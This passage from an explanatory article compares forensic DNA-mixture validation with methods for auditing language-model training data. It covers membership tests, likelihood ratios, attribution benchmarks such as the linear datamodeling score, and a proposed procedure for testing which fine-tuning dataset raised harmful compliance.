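Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that don't require retraining. A publisher could hide a random nine-digit number in each article. Because the number is random, a model that was never exposed to it would have at most a 1% chance of ranking it in the top 1% of possibilities. The publisher could instead add a *watermark*, a statistical pattern in the choice of words, and look for it in the model's output. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) uses watermarks to test for fine-tuning datasets, using only the model's answers. The third kind of evidence is a long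 passage that the model reproduces word for word, if the prompt doesn't supply it.

Random numbers and watermarks have to be added to the data before training. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using random strings that are already there, such as shortened web addresses and the long codes that identify versions of software. For each real string, the method generates 127 others by the same rule and checks whether the model favours the real one. With 100 real strings per dataset, the test identified all 31 training sets and wrongly flagged none of seven sets that the developers hadn't used.

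Seven tests are too few to establish a low error rate, since a method with a true error rate of 35% would have about a 5% chance of passing them all. The better reason to trust the method is that the comparison strings come from the same random process as the real ones. When Rossi and colleagues deliberately generated strings that didn't quite match, false positives returned. The method also can't show which dataset the model saw a string in, because the same code or link may appear in several.

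*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) aims instead to select a group of texts while limiting the expected proportion that the developer didn't train on. This could help an auditor list probable training texts, but the auditor would still have to find suitable data for the calibration set that the method needs.

### Presence is not cause

These tests, like the ratio of 28 in the invented example, concern whether the developer used a dataset. In many audits, the training records already show whether it did. The company in the opening example knows that it fine-tuned its model on all four datasets and wants to know which one made the model comply with more harmful requests.

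The auditor can also use the reference models for this, but in a different way. Models trained with A comply 12% of the time and those trained without it 6%, so the estimated effect of A is 6 percentage points. With ten models of each kind, the standard error is about 1.3 points, and a 95% interval runs from about 3 to 9 points. This calculation doesn't use the suspect model's own rate of 14%, which was central to the likelihood ratio.

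A likelihood ratio can strongly favour a dataset's presence in the mixture even if the dataset had little effect on the model. Suppose a dataset raises compliance from 6% to 6.5%, and the rate varies between seeds by only 0.1 points. An observed rate of 6.5% would give a ratio of about 270,000 in favour of the developer having used the dataset, although removing it would hardly change the model. The most reliable tests for presence are even less informative about cause. They check whether the developer's model has memorised random numbers and codes, which it can do without any effect on how it answers harmful requests.

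### A ratio for what the dataset did

Forensic scientists sometimes calculate likelihood ratios for propositions about what someone did, as in the trials with the knife sheath. An auditor could do the same for a dataset if the expected result of an experiment depended on which proposition was true.

Suppose a supplier claims that its dataset had no effect, while a customer claims that it raised harmful compliance by 6 points. They train four models with the dataset and four without it. If the standard deviation between seeds is 3 points, the standard error of the difference is about 2.1 points. If the observed difference is 5 points, the likelihood ratio is

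$$\frac{e^{-(5-6)^2/9}}{e^{-(5-0)^2/9}} = e^{24/9} \approx 14$$

in favour of the customer. The 9 is twice the square of the standard error.

This ratio depends on what the customer claimed. It would be about 6 if the customer had claimed an effect of 2 points, and 0.07, which favours the supplier, if the customer had claimed 12. The customer therefore has to commit to a figure before seeing the results. A claim that the dataset had "some effect" is too vague to give a ratio unless the auditor also knows how large the effects of such datasets usually are. A 95% interval, here about 1 to 9 points, doesn't require a claim, and readers can compare any figure with it. It is the better choice unless the parties are arguing over two definite numbers.

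A ratio is more useful for comparing explanations that involve several datasets. In the two-stage training example above, a model trained without the earlier source should comply about 20% of the time if the later dataset taught the harmful behaviour, and about 2% of the time if the later dataset only triggered it.

With a standard deviation of 3 points, an observed rate of 17% would give a ratio of about 160,000 in favour of teaching. That figure assumes the normal curve is still accurate five standard deviations from its average, and a handful of training runs can't show how often such extreme results occur. The auditor can justifiably report that the result fits teaching far better than the alternative, but should not report the figure of 160,000.

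## How should an attribution be tested before anyone relies on it?

To learn how often an attribution method is wrong, auditors have to test it on models where they already know which source caused the behaviour. Forensic laboratories likewise have to validate DNA-analysis programs such as STRmix on mixtures they have made from known people's DNA before using them in casework.

### Tests on DNA mixtures of known composition

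In a validation study, the likelihood ratio should be above 1 for people who contributed to the mixture and below 1 for everyone else. Butler and colleagues explain that laboratories can also check *calibration*, which is whether ratios of a given size occur as often as they should. For example, a well-calibrated program should give a ratio of 1,000 or more to at most one in 1,000 people who left no DNA. Nobody can check whether a particular value is right, because no sample has a single true ratio. Checking calibration directly at a ratio of a billion would take more than a billion comparisons with people who left no DNA.

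DNA proficiency tests examine the analysts as well as the software. A company sends out DNA samples, and analysts report whether each reference profile matches. Butler (2024) reviewed 135 of these tests in *Summarized Information from Publicly Accessible Validation Studies*. Of the 270 evidence samples in those tests, only 15 had DNA from three people and only one had DNA from four. The harder samples produced far more mistakes. In one 2022 test, all 35 participants correctly included the suspect in a two-person mixture. For a three-person mixture containing little of the suspect's DNA, 11 included him, 13 wrongly excluded him and 11 called the result inconclusive.

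In an interlaboratory study, many laboratories analyse the same sample or data file. *NIST interlaboratory studies involving DNA mixtures (MIX05 and MIX13)* (2018) covers two of the best known, which involved 69 laboratories in 2005 and 108 in 2013. The table shows how much the reported strength of the evidence varied in these two studies, in a Spanish and Portuguese study that used the program LRmix, and in a 2024 proficiency test.

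| Sample | Laboratories or participants | Reported strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| MIX05, person who left more of the DNA | 7 using the same test kits | 10²⁰ to 10²² |
| MIX05, person who left less of the DNA | The same 7 | 10⁵ to 10¹⁵ |
| MIX13, two people in equal amounts | 108 | Spread over more than 20 powers of ten |
| LRmix study, three people | 15 | 2.6 × 10³ to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 2024 proficiency test, four people | 48 who gave a ratio | 10² to 10²⁸ |

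All 108 laboratories in MIX13 correctly included the contributor to the two-person mixture, but they disagreed on how strongly the evidence supported this, partly because they used different statistics. Gill and colleagues attribute the LRmix results mainly to human choices, such as the assumed probability of drop-out.

MIX13 also included a four-person mixture designed to contain all of an innocent suspect's alleles. About 68% of the laboratories wrongly included that suspect. Some practitioners called the sample "over engineered" and argued that such a chance match should not count as a false inclusion.

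Better software has reduced the variation but not eliminated it. Butler and colleagues summarise a 2024 comparison in which Greenspoon and colleagues ran STRmix and TrueAllele on 48 mixtures, giving 152 pairs of ratios. The two ratios were within a factor of 100 of each other in 52% of pairs, and differed by a factor of 10,000 or more in 26%. Most of the large differences would not have changed the conclusion, but 9% of all pairs differed in a way that could have changed it. For one four-person mixture, TrueAllele gave a ratio below one in ten million and STRmix gave one above a million, which strongly support opposite conclusions. The programs had treated missing alleles and stutter differently.

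Analysts can disagree even before they calculate a ratio. *DNAmix 2021* describes a study that used samples chosen to resemble real casework. Butler reports that two laboratories following their own procedures agreed only 66% of the time on whether a mixture was suitable for comparison.

### Why good average results are not enough

A draft of the NIST review counted 80 false exclusions and 18 false inclusions among 110,408 possible responses to proficiency tests, an error rate below 0.1%. Bille, Coble and colleagues (2022) investigated these errors in *Study of CTS DNA Proficiency Tests with Regard to DNA Mixture Interpretation* and attributed none of them to mixture interpretation or the software. They concluded that such tests are currently a poor measure of overall reliability, because some participants are students or trainees and the published results rarely give the cause of an error.

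More broadly, Butler and colleagues consider it inappropriate in the final NIST review to apply any overall reliability figure to a particular case, because many factors affect the result, including the number of people, the amount of DNA from each and how many alleles they share. Anyone assessing a case needs results from known samples of similar complexity. Good results on harder samples can also provide some reassurance.

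This argument applies equally to datasets. The language-model reader that found the planted source in Rosser and Lee's finance test mostly failed on the broader habits of an Olmo 3 model, so its success in the finance test was poor evidence of how it would do on those habits.

Butler and colleagues also want laboratories to publish their validation data in a standard format, including each sample's true composition, the ratio, the software settings and whether the person tested had contributed to the sample. Several laboratories replied that accreditation auditors had already reviewed their studies, and invited NIST to inspect them privately. The NIST team declined because outsiders would have to trust NIST instead of the laboratory. They add that the standard US audit checks whether a laboratory has done each type of study, not how well its method performed. Laboratories have a legitimate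 privacy concern, since the data can include donors' DNA profiles, but some research groups have published thousands of individual ratios.

### The linear datamodeling score

Machine-learning researchers usually test attribution methods with the *linear datamodeling score*, introduced alongside TRAK in 2023:

1. Choose many random subsets of the training examples, $S_1, \dots, S_m$, each containing, say, half the data.
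2. Train a model on each subset and measure the result, $y_j$, such as its loss on a test question.
3. Predict each result by adding up the attribution scores, $\tau_i$, of the examples in that subset.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the results:

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Bigl(\bigl(y_j\bigr)_{j=1}^m,\; \bigl(\textstyle\sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i\bigr)_{j=1}^m\Bigr)$$

Quirke and colleagues' comparison of influence methods was a test of this kind. It is demanding because it requires real retraining, but it doesn't show whether a method can measure the effect of a whole source.

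Random subsets almost never leave out an entire source. If a source has 1,000 examples and each has a 50% chance of selection, nearly every subset will contain between 450 and 550 of them. The score therefore tests small changes in the source's share, while the auditor wants to know what happens when the share falls to zero. Building the subsets by including or excluding whole sources at random would fix this.

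A rank correlation also doesn't measure whether the estimated effects are the right size. If a method underestimates every effect by half, its score doesn't change, but an auditor using it would report a 6-point effect as 3 points.

Even on a test that uses whole sources, a method can score well and still be wrong about the effect of removing one. In the earlier example, either dataset alone is enough to raise harmful compliance by 18 points, and each has a Shapley value of 9 points. Suppose a method gives each dataset that value. Its predicted changes are 0, 9, 9 and 18 points for neither dataset, A alone, B alone and both, while the true changes are 0, 18, 18 and 18. The rank correlation is 0.82, yet the scores imply that removing A from the full mixture would lower compliance by 9 points, when it would have no effect.

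### Planting invented facts

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested attribution methods on facts that a model could have learned from only one place. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on documents about invented functions that always return the same value, or about invented rules for sorting objects into queues. They then asked the model about a fact in new wording and checked whether each method ranked the documents that taught that fact above the rest.

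They changed one feature of the data at a time. Some versions had one document per fact and others had up to 50, all worded differently. For the function task, they also added *distractors*, documents that copied the format of the test question but described an irrelevant function. *Recall* is the fraction of the correct documents that a method ranks at the top. If 50 documents teach a fact, recall is the fraction of them in the top 50.

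On the function task, increasing the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50 cut TRAK's recall from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding distractors reduced TRAK's recall to nearly zero. On the sorting task, no gradient method exceeded 0.32. BM25, the keyword search, did well throughout because the invented names and attributes were distinctive.

These results are discouraging for an auditor, because a source often contains many examples that teach the same thing. A test with one document per fact would have made TRAK look reliable. Keyword search is unlikely to work in general, since a harmless-looking dataset may share no distinctive words with the harmful answers it causes.

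Yu and colleagues trace part of the problem to the usual loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. They compare it with the negative log-odds, $-\log[p/(1-p)]$:

$$\nabla L_{\text{usual}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

Once a model has learned a fact, it assigns a probability $p$ close to 1 to the tokens that state it, so their gradients almost disappear. At $p = 0.99$, the usual gradient is 1% as large as the alternative. Averaging over a whole document also dilutes the few important tokens with many irrelevant ones.

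The simplest gradient method had a recall of 0.01 with 50 documents per fact and distractors. Counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised it to 0.30, switching to log-odds raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. The researchers found these changes using their own benchmark, so better evidence comes from a different one, where log-odds improved three methods' performance in retraining tests by up to 4.9 times. But all these experiments concern facts, and a tendency such as harmful compliance may not depend on a few tokens.

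### Different kinds of method often disagree

An auditor might try to confirm an attribution by repeating it with another method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. Four use gradients, three use the model's internal states, two use text embeddings (vectors that represent meaning) from other models, and three use overlap in wording.

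They measured how well the methods' full rankings agreed, whether one method's scores could predict which of two examples another would rank higher, and whether the methods treated the same documents as similar. Methods of the same kind had moderately similar rankings. Agreement between methods of different kinds was low and varied by task, but was consistent across models.

Two gradient methods use much of the same information, so their agreement on a dataset provides less confirmation than it seems to. Agreement between a gradient method and a language-model reader would be more persuasive, but Schoenegger and Roth found that even agreement between different kinds of method could partly reflect shared wording or the format of the prompts. They compared the methods with one another rather than with retraining, so their results don't show which method is right when two disagree.

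### A test that an auditor could run

The following proposed procedure combines ideas from forensic science and machine learning, and is not an established standard. Suppose the auditor in the opening example suspects the general-instruction dataset, which makes up 10% of the fine-tuning data.

1. Write down the claim before starting, including the behaviour, the comparison and the score at which the method will count a source as responsible. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, point out that removing data, reweighting it and replacing a mixture are different interventions, so evidence about one doesn't establish the effect of another.
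2. Create a source that raises harmful compliance and give it a share of about 10%. It should look as harmless as the suspect dataset does. Measure its effect by training models with and without it.
3. Create an innocent source in the same style, for example by having the same language model answer similar prompts. Confirm by retraining that it has little effect on compliance. Train some test models with the harmful source and others with the innocent one in its place.
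4. Ask someone who doesn't know which models contain the harmful source to apply the attribution method. Record how often the method names each planted source.
5. Repeat this with a second method that uses a different kind of information, then apply both methods to the real model.
6. Retrain the real model without the dataset they name, using several seeds. Compare the result with removing the same number of examples at random, and check whether the model's general abilities have changed.
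7. Publish every result, including missed sources, false accusations and inconclusive tests.

The comparison with random removal matters because removing any data can change a behaviour, as it did in the finance test. Checking general abilities matters because removing data can also damage them. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment where removing the half of the training documents most associated with toxicity reduced toxic output by 33%, but also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

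Steps 2 to 4 provide the error rates that an influence score lacks. Suppose the auditor trains 20 models with the harmful source and 20 with the innocent one, and the method names the harmful source in 16 and the innocent source in three. The method is then about 5 times as likely to name a source that raises compliance as one that only resembles it, a likelihood ratio of (16 ÷ 20) ÷ (3 ÷ 20). A method with a true false-positive rate of 14% would still name the innocent source in none of the 20 models about 5% of the time, so even a result with no false positives can't justify a ratio in the thousands from a test of this size.

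Training those 40 models would take about 37 processor-hours at the speed of Siboni and Rostami's small fine-tuning runs, not counting the runs needed to measure the planted sources' effects. The developer could publish the planted sources without revealing its own data, which avoids the main privacy problem forensic laboratories have.

For pretraining data, the auditor would probably have to use a much smaller model, so the test would be less like the real case. A planted source may also be easier to find than a real cause spread thinly over several datasets. The auditor could vary the planted source's share and split its examples among several datasets to find where the method begins to fail. If the real case lies beyond that point, the auditor should report that the method hasn't passed a relevant test, even if it gives one dataset a very high score.
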